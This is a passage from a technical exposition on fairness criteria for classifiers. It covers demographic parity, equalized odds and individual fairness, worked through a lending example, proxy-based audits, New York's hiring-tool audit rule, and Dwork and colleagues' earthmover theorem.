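To equalise the rates in its data, the bank would refuse some people with F in group b, the group it had already treated more harshly.

Kallus and Zhou trace the problem to what they call disparate benefit of the doubt. Suppose the creditworthy people from group b in the data have higher scores than those in group b generally, because the bank took only the safest of them, and the opposite is true of group a. They prove that equalising true-positive rates on such data can never favour group b among all applicants and will usually disadvantage it. They concede that this condition is often too strong, since a sensible lender picks safer applicants from both groups. A weaker version of the result covers this case, requiring only that screening distorted group b's scores more than group a's over the range in which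 the new thresholds lie.

Their proofs do not cover parity, but parity can fail in the same way, as it did in the earlier example, where the gap grew from 40 points to 48.

They also studied New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched people on the street. They trained a model on records of stops to predict who was not carrying a weapon, then adjusted it so that, among the people police had stopped, it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that in the city's population, the share of innocent people the model would target was 11% for White people, 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for White Hispanic people.

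### Reweighting the records

Nobody has searched a random sample of New Yorkers, so the figures for the whole city come from reweighting. This technique counts each record in proportion to how many people it stands for:

weight = 1 / P(D = 1 ∣ X, A).

Suppose the bank had accepted all 20 people with F in group b and 20 of the 80 without it. Lending to people with F would select 20 of the 40 past borrowers in that group, or 50%. Each borrower without F had a one in four chance of acceptance, so is weighted to count as four people. The weighted selection rate is 20/(20 + 80) = 20%, which is the correct rate for all 100 people in the group.

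A bank that kept every application form can calculate selection rates directly, so it does not need weights to check parity. Weights are useful when the forms are gone but the bank knows its old acceptance rates, or when another source describes the population.

Reweighting cannot make up for the missing records of people who had no chance of acceptance. If the bank had accepted nobody in group b who lacked F, it would have no records of such people to count more heavily.

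To estimate true-positive rates, Kallus and Zhou also assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same features and group, those the bank accepted were as likely to repay as those it refused. Suppose a loan officer used reference letters, which the bank did not record, to choose applicants who were more likely to repay. Of the 20 borrowers without F, 10 repay instead of the expected 4. Weighting counts these 10 as 40 repayers, when there are only 16, and the estimated true-positive rate falls from 53% to 31%. The assumption can also fail because of applicants' choices, for instance if the most creditworthy take better offers elsewhere.

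The estimated selection rate would still be 20%, because it does not depend on who repays. Parity therefore needs one fewer assumption than equalized odds here, if the weights are right and the new classifier uses only recorded features.

Getting the weights right can be hard. For stop-and-frisk, Kallus and Zhou compared the stops with census data on race and police precinct. They had to assume that, within each precinct and race, everything else in the records was as common among residents as among the people police stopped. The records include officers' reasons for suspicion, which are unlikely to describe the average resident, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding.

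### Inferring the group from a proxy

American lenders that offer credit cards or car loans may not require applicants to state their race, yet they must show that they do not discriminate by race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes how regulators used borrowers' surnames and addresses to estimate the probability that each borrower belonged to each racial group, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The regulators' estimates supported a $98 million fine against a car lender. Critics objected that the method exaggerated disparities, and Chen and colleagues set out to explain why.

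Auditors usually use such probabilities to assign each person to a group if the probability is above a threshold, and leave out anyone who is not above it for any group. They can instead include everyone and weight them by probability, so that a person with a 70% chance of belonging to group a and a 30% chance of belonging to group b counts as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b.

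Both can go badly wrong in the lending example. As before, 20 people in group a and 60 in group b live in the north of the town, and address is unrelated to F within each group. The bank lends to everyone with F, which means 56 of the 120 people in the south and 24 of the 80 in the north. An auditor who knows only addresses assigns the whole south to group a and the whole north to group b. The estimated selection rates are 47% and 30%, so the gap appears to be 17 points when it is 40. If the auditor uses weights instead, the gap appears to be only 7 points.

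Chen and colleagues give two examples in which the gap looks larger than it is. In both, a rich district has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and a poor district has the reverse. In the first example, the bank lends to everyone in the rich district and nobody in the poor one. In the second, it accepts 70% of group a and 80% of group b in the rich district, and 20% and 30% in the poor one.

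| Lending policy | True gap | Gap with assigned groups | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with F, north and south | 40 points | 17 points | 7 points |
| Everyone in the rich district, nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| More loans in the rich district, group b favoured within each | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Assigning people to groups by address treats every difference between districts as a difference between groups. This overstates the gap if the districts have very different acceptance rates, and understates it if most of the difference is between neighbours, as in the first row, because neighbours all receive the same label.

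The weighted estimate has only one source of error, which is unequal treatment of people with the same proxy value. For two groups,

true gap − weighted gap = c / (π_a π_b),

where π is a group's share of the applicants and c is the average covariance, within districts, between belonging to group a and getting a loan. In the first row, c is 0.083 and each share is one half, so the estimate is 33 points too low. In the second row, the bank treats all neighbours alike, so c is zero and the estimate is exact.

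A group-blind classifier treats people with identical inputs the same, so the weighted estimate is correct if the proxy includes everything the classifier uses. In the first row, that means estimating membership from F as well as the address. But this requires data on how common F is in each group within each district, which a bank that doesn't record group membership rarely has.

Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include applicants' self-reported race. They ignored that information and inferred race from the census make-up of each neighbourhood. Assigning groups overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants had lower acceptance rates in neighbourhoods where their own group was concentrated. Raising the threshold increased the error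 and excluded more applicants, from 6.5% at a threshold of 0.5 to 63% at 0.9. Weighting understated the gaps.

Lower thresholds were more accurate in these data, but Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this, because two opposite errors happened to cancel. If acceptance rates differ both between and within neighbourhoods, an auditor who sees only the estimate cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

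### Bounds from separate datasets

An auditor can instead calculate every parity gap consistent with the available data. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider a bank that has its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, and a census that records occupation and ethnicity but not savings. Many joint distributions of the three variables fit both datasets, and each implies a parity gap.

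In the lending example, the bank knows how many loans it made in the north and south, and a census gives the number of people from each group in each area. If an area has n_a people from group a, n_b from group b and L loans, then group a received between max(0, L − n_b) and min(L, n_a) of the loans.

| | Group a | Group b | Loans | Fewest to group a | Most to group a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 80 | 40 | 56 | 16 | 56 |
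| North | 20 | 60 | 24 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 80 | 16 | 76 |

If group a received 16 of the 80 loans, group b received 64, and the gap is −48 points. If group a received 76, the gap is 72 points. The true gap of 40 points lies between these bounds, but the auditor cannot tell which group the bank favours.

The bounds are tighter if the shared variable is closely related to the decision or the group. Suppose the datasets share occupation instead of address. The 90 office workers, 65 from group a and 25 from group b, received 76 of the 80 loans. The other 110 people, 35 from group a and 75 from group b, received 4. Group a then has between 51 and 69 loans, and the gap is between 22 and 58 points. The auditor still does not know the exact gap but can be sure that group a received loans at a higher rate.

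Ramineni and colleagues search up to 10,000 possible combinations for each pair of datasets. In 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no variables, the bounds always contained the true gap, but they were 57 points apart on average. The midpoint of such a range is an unreliable estimate of the true gap. When the researchers averaged all the possible gaps in each case, the errors cancelled out across the simulations, but their standard deviation was 15 points, as large as many of the gaps auditors look for.

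Wide bounds can still be useful in practice. On a simplified version of Adult, every possible ratio of selection rates was below 0.8, so the classifier would have failed the four-fifths rule whatever the missing data contained. All such conclusions depend on the census describing people like the bank's applicants. Ramineni and colleagues allow for some mismatch by keeping the census figures and using the bank's data only for how savings vary within each occupation.

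### How missing labels affect the choice of method

Auditors may also use group labels to choose among methods for reducing unfairness. An experiment on four of the American Community Survey tasks tested how much this choice depends on having complete labels. It compared an ordinary model with four fairness methods and recorded which of the five an auditor would recommend under each of several criteria. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels but a different random seed changed it in 53.8%.

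The recommendation was thus unstable even without missing labels. It changed in 20% of comparisons when 80% of the labels were available and in 43% when 10% were. With no labels, it changed in 60%, which is above the baseline. But two of the fairness methods reproduce the ordinary model when there are no labels, so many of these changes were between identical models. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 44%.

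In the baseline, however, a new seed changed the sample of people as well as the random steps in the methods, whereas hiding labels left the sample unchanged. Rerunning the audit on a fixed sample might change fewer recommendations, and some of the results for missing labels could then exceed the baseline. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether an auditor can measure the parity gap without labels, since an auditor might recommend the right method while badly misjudging the gap.

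The results for parity alone concern a different risk. Narrowing the gap between races or sexes may hide a loss for a smaller group, such as women of one race. The experiment counted a loss if the gap between such combined groups widened or the lowest accuracy among them fell.

| Method | Loss after narrowing the parity gap by race | Loss after narrowing the parity gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting the training records | 28% | 31% |
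| Mixing training records across groups | 61% | 73% |
| Separate thresholds for each group | 94% | 95% |

The baseline for these rates is 55%, which is how often an apparent improvement for race or sex between two runs of the ordinary model came with such a loss. The rate for separate thresholds was much higher, but those thresholds were set to satisfy equalized odds, and they lowered accuracy for the whole population about as much as for the worst-off group. Among the versions accurate enough for an auditor to accept, the rate across all criteria was 62%, which is not clearly different from the baseline.

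### Applicants of unknown group in New York

New York City requires employers to handle missing labels in a simple way. Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids them to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and to divide each group's rate by the highest one.

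These rates exclude applicants whose group is unknown. The auditor must state how many such applicants there are, and the employer must publish the number. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection added this requirement after public comments on an earlier draft. The rule sets no limit on the number and does not require the employer to publish how many of these applicants the tool selected.

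An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate.

Records can be missing as well as labels. An employer that has never used a tool may rely on an audit of other employers' applicants, who may be quite different from its own.

The rule's example shows how much the unknown applicants can matter. A tool assesses 2,571 people whose sex and race are known and 250 for whom at least one is unknown. It selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), a ratio of 0.84. If 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall below four fifths. The comparison between men and women is less sensitive to the missing data. The tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, and even if all 250 were women whom it rejected, the ratio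 would be 0.81.

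## The argument that parity permits unfairness to individuals

New York's auditors compare selection rates, which show what share of each group a hiring tool chose but not which people. The best-known argument against parity as a definition of fairness, made by Dwork and colleagues in 2011, starts from this fact and has four steps.

1. Parity constrains only the average decision in each group.
2. Many different sets of decisions have the same averages.
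3. Some of those sets wrong particular people.
4. A classifier can therefore satisfy parity and still be unfair, so parity is not sufficient for fairness.

Step 1 follows from the definition but is easy to misread. Bargh and colleagues write that under parity, individuals in both groups have an equal probability of the favourable decision. This is true of a person drawn at random from each group, but not of any particular person. If a bank lends to exactly the people with the feature F, each applicant's probability of getting a loan is either 0 or 1, whatever the group averages are.

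Step 2 is a matter of counting. A bank that lends to 60 people in each group of 100 satisfies parity whichever 60 it chooses, and there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways to choose them from each group. Most of these choices would be very inaccurate, but many remain even if the bank must also be accurate. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary model on each of five datasets, then used several methods to train fairer models with similar accuracy and parity. For each fairer model, they listed the people whose decisions had changed from the ordinary model's. On every dataset, less than 9% of the people on at least one list were on all of them.

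That measure is strict, because a single unusual method can keep someone off the shared list. But Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times, and with some methods chance largely determined who gained or lost from parity. On the Adult dataset, one method changed 18.9% of decisions in an average run, but only 0.06% of people had their decision changed in every run. Another method, with no randomness, changed the same 11.2% of decisions each time.

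### Who has a complaint

Step 3 requires examples of people with a legitimate complaint, and Dwork and colleagues give three. In the one they call "reduced utility", an organisation is looking for talent. In the protected group, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance. Among everyone else it is the other way round. The organisation does not know this and selects people who studied economics.

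Suppose each group has 100 students, 50 of them talented. In group a, 40 talented students and 10 others study economics. In group b, 10 talented students and 40 others do. The rest study engineering. Recruiting all the economists takes 50% of each group, but 80% of the recruits from group a are talented and only 20% of those from group b. The 40 talented engineers in group b have the clearest complaint, since the organisation passed them over for less talented people, most of them from their own group. The organisation also loses talented recruits, which it could have avoided by using group membership and recruiting engineers from group b. That would also have satisfied parity.

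In the "self-fulfilling prophecy", someone who wants to discriminate against a group deliberately selects its unqualified members, so that their failure seems to justify excluding the group later. This denies qualified members their chance now and harms the whole group when the selector cites the bad record. If the favourable decision is a loan, the people selected may also have a complaint, because they take on debts they cannot repay.

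In "subset targeting", a seller satisfies parity for a group but treats parts of it very differently. Suppose a seller shows an advert to 200 of the 1,000 people in each group, choosing the people most likely to be interested in group b and the least likely in group a. If 100 viewers from group b click on it and 2 from group a do, the seller can infer that someone who clicked belongs to group b and be right 98% of the time. Exact parity guarantees only that group membership can't be inferred from seeing the advert, and a click also depends on the viewer. People in group b have lost some privacy, and people in group a who would have wanted the product never heard of it.

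### How selection makes a track record

The lending example can illustrate the self-fulfilling prophecy with numbers. As before, 60 people in group a and 20 in group b have F, and 90% of people with F would repay, compared with 20% of people without it. Suppose the bank has money for 40 loans and makes 20 in each group. In group a it lends to people with F, and 18 of the 20 repay. In group b, the result depends on how it chooses borrowers. The last column assumes, as in the earlier profit example, that the bank gains 18 on a repaid loan and loses 82 on a default.

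| Borrowers chosen in group b | Number with F | Number who repay | Repayment rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with F | 20 | 18 | 90% | 160 |
| At random (average result) | 4 | 6.8 | 34% | −960 |
| People without F | 0 | 4 | 20% | −1,240 |

The selection rate is 20% in both groups in every row, so an auditor who checks parity cannot tell the rows apart. Yet in the bottom row the bank refuses all 20 people in group b who have F, while people with F in group a have a one in three chance of a loan. Later, the bank can point out that 90% of its borrowers in group a repaid, compared with only 20% of its borrowers in group b.

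A careful analyst would compare borrowers with the same features. After random selection, the four borrowers in group b who had F would mostly have repaid, just as in group a, although four people are too few to prove much. After the malicious selection, there would be no such borrowers to compare, because the bank would never have lent to the people who could have provided evidence against its claim.

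### Motive and poor data

A common reply is that nobody who wants to make money would choose borrowers this way. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) attributes the self-fulfilling prophecy to random, careless or malicious selection, and argues that a decision-maker can repair some of the criterion's main weaknesses by choosing the most useful decisions that satisfy parity. The table partly supports this, since a bank that set out to discredit group b would lose 1,240 on loans that could have earned it 160.

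However, the reply assumes that the bank can recognise good borrowers in both groups. If it has no record of F for anyone in group b, or too few past borrowers there to learn that F matters, it can do no better than choose at random within that group. A bank that maximised profit under parity, with 20 loans in each group, would then end up in the middle row without any malice. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* likewise warns that a classifier can accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other because it has little or no training data on one of them.

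Random lending at least produces outcomes for people in group b both with and without F, so a bank that starts recording F could learn to choose better. But a bank that looks only at group totals would draw the wrong conclusion from the same loans.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) adds that decision-makers can game several fairness criteria, but that parity is particularly easy to game, partly because its formula does not include the true outcome. A selector can fill a quota with anyone, and an auditor who checks only parity will not notice.

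### Interviews and hiring

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) gives a version of the argument in which the employer loses much less by cheating. The employer deliberately interviews unqualified members of the protected group, expecting them to fail. The interviews satisfy parity, but the employer still discriminates in hiring.

Suppose the employer interviews 20 of 100 applicants from each group. It invites the strongest applicants from group a and the weakest from group b, then hires everyone who does well. If 16 people from group a succeed and nobody from group b does, the parity gap is zero for interviews and 16 percentage points for jobs. The qualified applicants in group b lose their chance immediately. The employer wastes 20 interviews on group b but makes no bad hires, so the argument from profit is much weaker here than in lending.

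Dwork and colleagues had described a milder form of this. They report that some firms are audited on whether they interview enough minority candidates, and apparently take less care to invite the best of those candidates. Their source is a private communication, so it is hard to know how common the practice is.

Auditing the final decisions would expose the employer in this example, but auditing those decisions alone could miss unfairness at an earlier stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, a written test for promotion to supervisor eliminated 46% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants. The state agency then chose among those who had passed, selecting 22.9% of all the Black applicants and 13.5% of all the White ones, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank. In its 1982 opinion, which Leagle reproduces, the US Supreme Court held that this "bottom line" was no defence. The law mainly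 protects the individual employee, so the agency could not justify excluding some Black applicants by pointing to its selection of others.

### Parts of a group

Dwork and colleagues illustrate subset targeting with a medical example. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are HIV-positive, and 100 of these have AIDS. HIV status is protected, but an advertiser especially wants to reach people with AIDS. It shows its advert to all 100 of them, to none of the other 900 people with HIV, and to 9,900 of the 99,000 people without HIV. The selection rate is 10% both for people with HIV and for people without it, so parity holds. Yet people with AIDS make up 1% of the audience, compared with 0.1% of the population.

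In the same example, an advertiser that wanted to avoid people with AIDS could instead refuse to do business with exactly these 10,000 people. Parity would still hold, and every person with AIDS would lose access. Dwork and colleagues say the advertiser would lose only a small amount of business among people without HIV. Here it would lose a tenth of that business, turning away 99 people without HIV for every person with AIDS. It could reduce the loss by choosing people without HIV who were unlikely to buy anything, but a scheme like this loses little business only if the targeted people are a small part of the protected group.

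In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a related problem, in which a classifier appears fair to each group separately but badly violates the criterion for a subgroup defined by a combination of protected attributes, such as Black women. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, race and sex are unrelated, each divides the population in half, and the classifier accepts only Black men and White women.

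| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Parity holds for race and for sex, but every Black woman and every White man is certain to be refused. Such gerrymandering is a special case of subset targeting in which the subgroups are defined by protected attributes. In the earlier example, the attribute was interest in a product, which need not be protected.

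An auditor in New York must report selection rates for combinations of sex and race, and so would catch this example. Longer lists of attributes are harder to check. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, many of which would contain few applicants or none. Kearns and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions in computer science, that for some natural families of subgroups no efficient method is guaranteed to find a mistreated subgroup in every dataset that has one. Ordinary learning methods may still find such subgroups in practice.

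Gerrymandering does not require intent. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness methods, including reweighting, often satisfy constraints on single attributes but leave substantial violations for combined groups. The evidence from the American Community Survey experiment described earlier is more mixed, since losses for combined groups were less common after weighting the training records than after rerunning the ordinary model.

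This objection also has a limit. Kearns and colleagues point out that if subgroups may be defined after seeing the decisions, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the subgroup of people it misclassifies. Nobody could satisfy parity for every such subgroup. A complaint about a subgroup therefore needs an independent reason why that subgroup matters, such as the stigma attached to AIDS or a history of discrimination against Black women.

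### A catalogue of discriminatory practices

In an appendix, Dwork and colleagues list six practices they want a definition of fairness to prevent. Parity only partly addresses most of them.

| Practice | What the decision-maker does | What parity prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit discrimination | Gives members of a group a worse outcome because of their membership | A lower selection rate, but not a worse choice of people within the group |
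| Redundant encoding | Replaces the test for membership with an equivalent test on other features | The same |
| Redlining | Denies services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour | A lower rate for the group, but not the exclusion of a neighbourhood |
| Cutting off a segment | Refuses a segment in which the group is over-represented, though not necessarily a majority | A lower rate for the group, but not the exclusion of the segment |
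| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Selects the wrong members of the group, deliberately or at random | Nothing, if the selection rates match |
| Reverse tokenism | Refuses an outstanding outsider so as to rebut charges of discrimination | The lower rate that the token is meant to excuse, but not the refusal of the token |

Redlining shows why the protection is partial. In the lending example with addresses, 20 people in group a and 60 in group b live in the north of the town. A group-aware bank could refuse everyone in the north, then lend to all 40 southern members of group b and to 40 of the 80 southern members of group a. Both selection rates would be 40%, but nobody in the north would get a loan. As Dwork and colleagues say, parity neutralises a proxy's effect on the group's total, but people in the refused district may gain nothing from that.

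### What equalized odds would exclude

Equalized odds takes qualifications into account, so it excludes some of these cases. In the recruitment example, the organisation violates the criterion by selecting 80% of the talented students in group a and 20% of those in group b. The criterion would also rule out the interview scheme if an auditor applied it to invitations, because it requires qualified applicants in both groups to have the same chance of an interview.

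In the lending table, the bank accepts 29% of the people in group a who would repay. In group b, it accepts 12% of such people if it chooses people without F, 20% if it chooses at random, and 53% if it makes its best choice. All three choices violate equalized odds. Because the groups have different base rates, no informative rule can satisfy both parity and equalized odds, so violating equalized odds does not alone show that the bank chose carelessly.

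An auditor would also struggle to measure the violation, because the bank does not know how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Similarly, the employer who never interviews strong applicants from group b does not know how many of them would have done the job well. The selector's own decisions often prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to measure a violation of equalized odds.

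A classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still be gerrymandered. If qualification is unrelated to race and sex in Kearns and colleagues' example, the classifier accepts half of the qualified and half of the unqualified people of each race and each sex. The HIV example also satisfies equalized odds if people with AIDS are as likely to be good customers as everyone else. Equalized odds constrains only averages, though over smaller sets of people, so steps 1 and 2 of the argument also apply to it. Krco and colleagues likewise found an overlap below 9% among models trained to satisfy equalized odds.

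### What the argument leaves standing

The argument also works against equalized odds, so it cannot be a reason to prefer that criterion to parity in general. It also doesn't show that parity is unnecessary. Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which a lack of parity does harm. The protected group makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores. So do 10% of everyone else, which is an equal number of people. A lender shows everyone with a low score an advert with less generous terms, which seems reasonable. A hostile lender could replace this with an insulting advert and drive away 90% of the protected group but only 10% of everyone else. This would still treat people with similar scores alike, but a parity check would reveal the difference between the groups.

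*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, someone can manipulate predictions even while satisfying individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar people similarly. Parity would block some of these manipulations, such as shifting a set of scores up or down together, because they can change the overall distribution of predictions.

The argument also depends on knowing who is qualified. If a bank's records understate how reliable group b is, some people the bank seems to have chosen badly may be good borrowers. Hertweck and colleagues discuss the view of Friedler and co-authors that, when measurement is biased against a group, rules that treat people with similar records alike are discriminatory. On that view, a complaint based on the records could reflect the bias that parity is meant to offset.

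### Permitted and required unfairness

An objection to parity is stronger if parity requires the unfairness than if parity only permits it. Parity only permits the unfairness if another set of decisions could satisfy parity without wronging anyone in the same way. In the recruitment example, the organisation could have recruited engineers from group b. In the lending table, the bank could have chosen the people with F. Parity doesn't require the bad choices in either case, so a further condition could exclude them and leave parity in place.

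The literature sometimes conflates the two kinds of objection. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) lists "reduced utility" as a criticism of parity, on the grounds that any additional constraint necessarily lowers utility. Like the perfect-predictor objection, this criticism is about what parity requires. But the case Dwork and colleagues call reduced utility is about what parity permits, since the organisation does badly because it ignores group membership, and the better policy also has equal selection rates. The word "necessarily" is also too strong, because a constraint does not lower utility when the best rule already satisfies it.

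However, strict parity often requires a decision-maker to treat similar people differently because of their group, as *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes. For example, the group-aware bank that reached parity at 60% accepted half the people without F in group b and none in group a, although all of them were equally likely to repay. Choosing different individuals would not remove this difference.

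Whether a bad track record is avoidable can depend on the common selection rate. With 20 loans in each group, the bank can achieve a 90% repayment rate in both. With 60 loans in each, the best it can do is 90% in group a and 43% in group b, because only 20 people in group b have F. Parity at the higher rate therefore gives group b a worse record, and anyone who later judges the group by that record would have to know how the bank selected its borrowers.

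## Individual fairness and when it agrees with parity

Parity compares only the groups' overall selection rates, so a rule can satisfy it while choosing the wrong people within a group. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues instead propose individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar treatment. They also prove how large the parity gap can be under this requirement.

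### The Lipschitz condition

Individual fairness starts from a similarity metric, d, which gives the distance between any two people with respect to the task. A distance of 0 means two loan applicants are alike in every way that matters for lending, and a distance of 1 means they are as different as possible. Like an ordinary distance, d is the same in both directions, and the distance between two people is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third person.

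The classifier is randomised. It gives each person x a probability of each outcome, written M(x), and then draws the decision by lot. The Lipschitz condition is that, for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the total variation distance, already used above to measure parity. If the bank either grants a loan or refuses it, M(x) reduces to a single number p(x), the probability that x gets the loan, and the condition becomes

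|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Fleisher (2021) gives an example from college admissions in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* Two applicants went to the same school and have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The metric does not include family wealth, and the distance between the applicants is 0.01. A model gives the wealthier applicant a 90% chance of admission and the other a 70% chance. This difference of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows.

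The classifier needs the lottery because sharp thresholds usually violate the condition. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference in their incomes divided by 100,000. A bank that lends to everyone who earns at least 40,000 accepts an applicant who earns exactly that and refuses one who earns 39,999, although the distance between them is only 0.00001. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that when features vary continuously, a rule without randomness can satisfy the condition only by giving everyone the same decision. An individually fair bank would have to raise the probability of a loan gradually with income. The drawback is that two people with identical applications may get different results from the draw. Fleisher also cites an argument that strictly requiring similar treatment would forbid useful cut-offs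 such as a minimum driving age.

### Choosing the best fair classifier

Treating everyone alike always satisfies the condition, so a bank needs a way to choose among fair classifiers. Dwork and colleagues use a loss function L(x, o), which states how much the decision-maker loses if person x receives outcome o. The best fair classifier solves this problem:

minimise the average over all people x of Σ P(o ∣ x) L(x, o)

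subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y.

Here P(o ∣ x) is the probability that M(x) gives to outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The loss and the constraints are linear in these probabilities, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. It can still be large, since the 200 applicants in the lending example form 19,900 pairs and a million would form about 500 billion. The solution also covers only the people in the program, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to newcomers is a further challenge.

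In the lending example, let the metric ignore group membership. Two people who both have the feature F, or who both lack it, are at distance 0, and a person with F is at distance δ from a person without it. Everyone with F must then have the same probability s of a loan, and everyone without F the same probability t. Lending to nobody is right in 104 of the 200 cases. Lending to all 80 people with F would add 64 correct decisions, because 72 of them would repay and 8 would not. Lending to the 120 people without F would remove 72, because only 24 would repay. The expected number of correct decisions is therefore

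104 + 64s − 72t, subject to |s − t| ≤ δ.

The best solution is t = 0 and s = δ. If δ is 0.5, each person with F has a 50% chance of a loan, nobody else gets one, and accuracy is 68%.

Dwork and colleagues designed this scheme so that nobody has to trust the decision-maker. Their example is an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which a credit card company used to decide which card to offer. The network would solve the linear program, and the card company could state its preferences only through the loss function. If the company sees only a visitor's segment, nothing it does with that information can violate the Lipschitz condition.

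### The earthmover theorem

An individually fair classifier can still have a parity gap, because the groups may differ in ways that the metric counts as relevant. The earthmover distance measures this difference. Imagine each group as a heap of earth spread over the different kinds of applicant, with one unit of earth in each heap. The earthmover distance is the lowest cost of reshaping one heap into the other, where moving a share h(x, y) from x to y costs h(x, y) × d(x, y):

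d_EM(a, b) = min Σ h(x, y) d(x, y),

subject to Σ_y h(x, y) = P_a(x), Σ_x h(x, y) = P_b(y) and h(x, y) ≥ 0.

P_a(x) is the share of group a that is of kind x. In the lending example, 60% of group a and 20% of group b have F. Turning group a's distribution into group b's means moving 40% of the total probability mass a distance δ, from "with F" to "without F", so the earthmover distance is 0.4δ.

Theorem 3.3 of the paper shows that the parity gap of an individually fair classifier is never more than the earthmover distance. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest possible gap equals the earthmover distance.

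A pairing argument proves the upper limit. Pair each member of group a with a member of group b. In the example, 20 pairs can consist of two people with F and 40 pairs of two people without it. In the other 40 pairs, the person from group a has F and the person from group b does not. Everyone appears in exactly one pair, so the parity gap is the average of p(x) − p(y) over the 100 pairs. The Lipschitz condition limits each of these differences to d(x, y), so the gap is at most the average distance within pairs, which is 0.4δ. The same reasoning works for every pairing, and the one with the smallest average distance gives the strictest limit. For groups of different sizes, a coupling replaces the pairing. This is a joint distribution of two people, X and Y, in which X is distributed like group a and Y like group b. Then

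parity gap = E[p(X) − p(Y)] ≤ E[d(X, Y)],

and the smallest possible value of the right side is the earthmover distance.

To show that some fair classifier reaches the limit, Dwork and colleagues treat the search for the largest gap as another linear program. It maximises

Σ (P_a(x) − P_b(x)) p(x)

subject to p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair and 0 ≤ p(x) ≤ 1. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with one variable for each constraint of the first, and the two have the same optimal value. Without the requirement that p(x) ≤ 1, the dual is exactly the earthmover problem, in which h(x, y) is the variable for the constraint on x and y. Leaving out this requirement makes no difference to the largest gap. Subtracting the same number from every p(x) does not change the gap, so one can make the smallest p(x) equal to 0. If no distance exceeds 1, the Lipschitz condition then keeps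 all the others at or below 1.

The table applies the theorem to the lending example.

| Distance between having and lacking F | Largest parity gap | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 84% |
| 0.7 | 28 points | 74% |
| 0.5 | 20 points | 68% |
| 0 | 0 | 52% |

At a distance of 1, the bank can lend to exactly the people with F, and the gap is 40 points, the same as with no fairness requirement. At 0.5, the gap is at most 20 points. At 0.7, which is the difference between the two repayment rates (90% and 20%), the gap is at most 28 points, which is the difference in base rates. A distance of 2 would give an earthmover distance of 0.8, but the gap still could not exceed 40 points. This is why the exact result requires distances of at most 1.

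Individual fairness therefore guarantees parity when the groups have the same distribution of relevant features, and near-parity when the earthmover distance between them is small. The theorem also covers decisions with more than two outcomes, because one can divide the outcomes into those that group a receives more often and the rest. If D instead compares ratios of probabilities, the earthmover distance is still an upper limit on the gap, but Dwork and colleagues left open how close the gap can come to that limit.

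### Requiring both at once

When the groups are far apart, a decision-maker who must satisfy both parity and individual fairness has almost no choice. Dwork and colleagues show this with the two loan advertisements described earlier, one of which offers better terms. The numbers for a population of 1,000 would be as follows.

| | Low credit score | High credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 90 | 10 |
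| Everyone else | 90 | 810 |

The metric puts people with similar scores very close together and the two clusters far apart. Let u be the probability that someone with a low score sees the better advertisement, and v the probability for someone with a high score. The overall probability of seeing it is 0.9u + 0.1v in the protected group and 0.1u + 0.9v among everyone else, so the parity gap is 0.8(v − u). Parity requires u = v, so the lender must ignore credit scores and give all 1,000 people the same chance of seeing the better advertisement.

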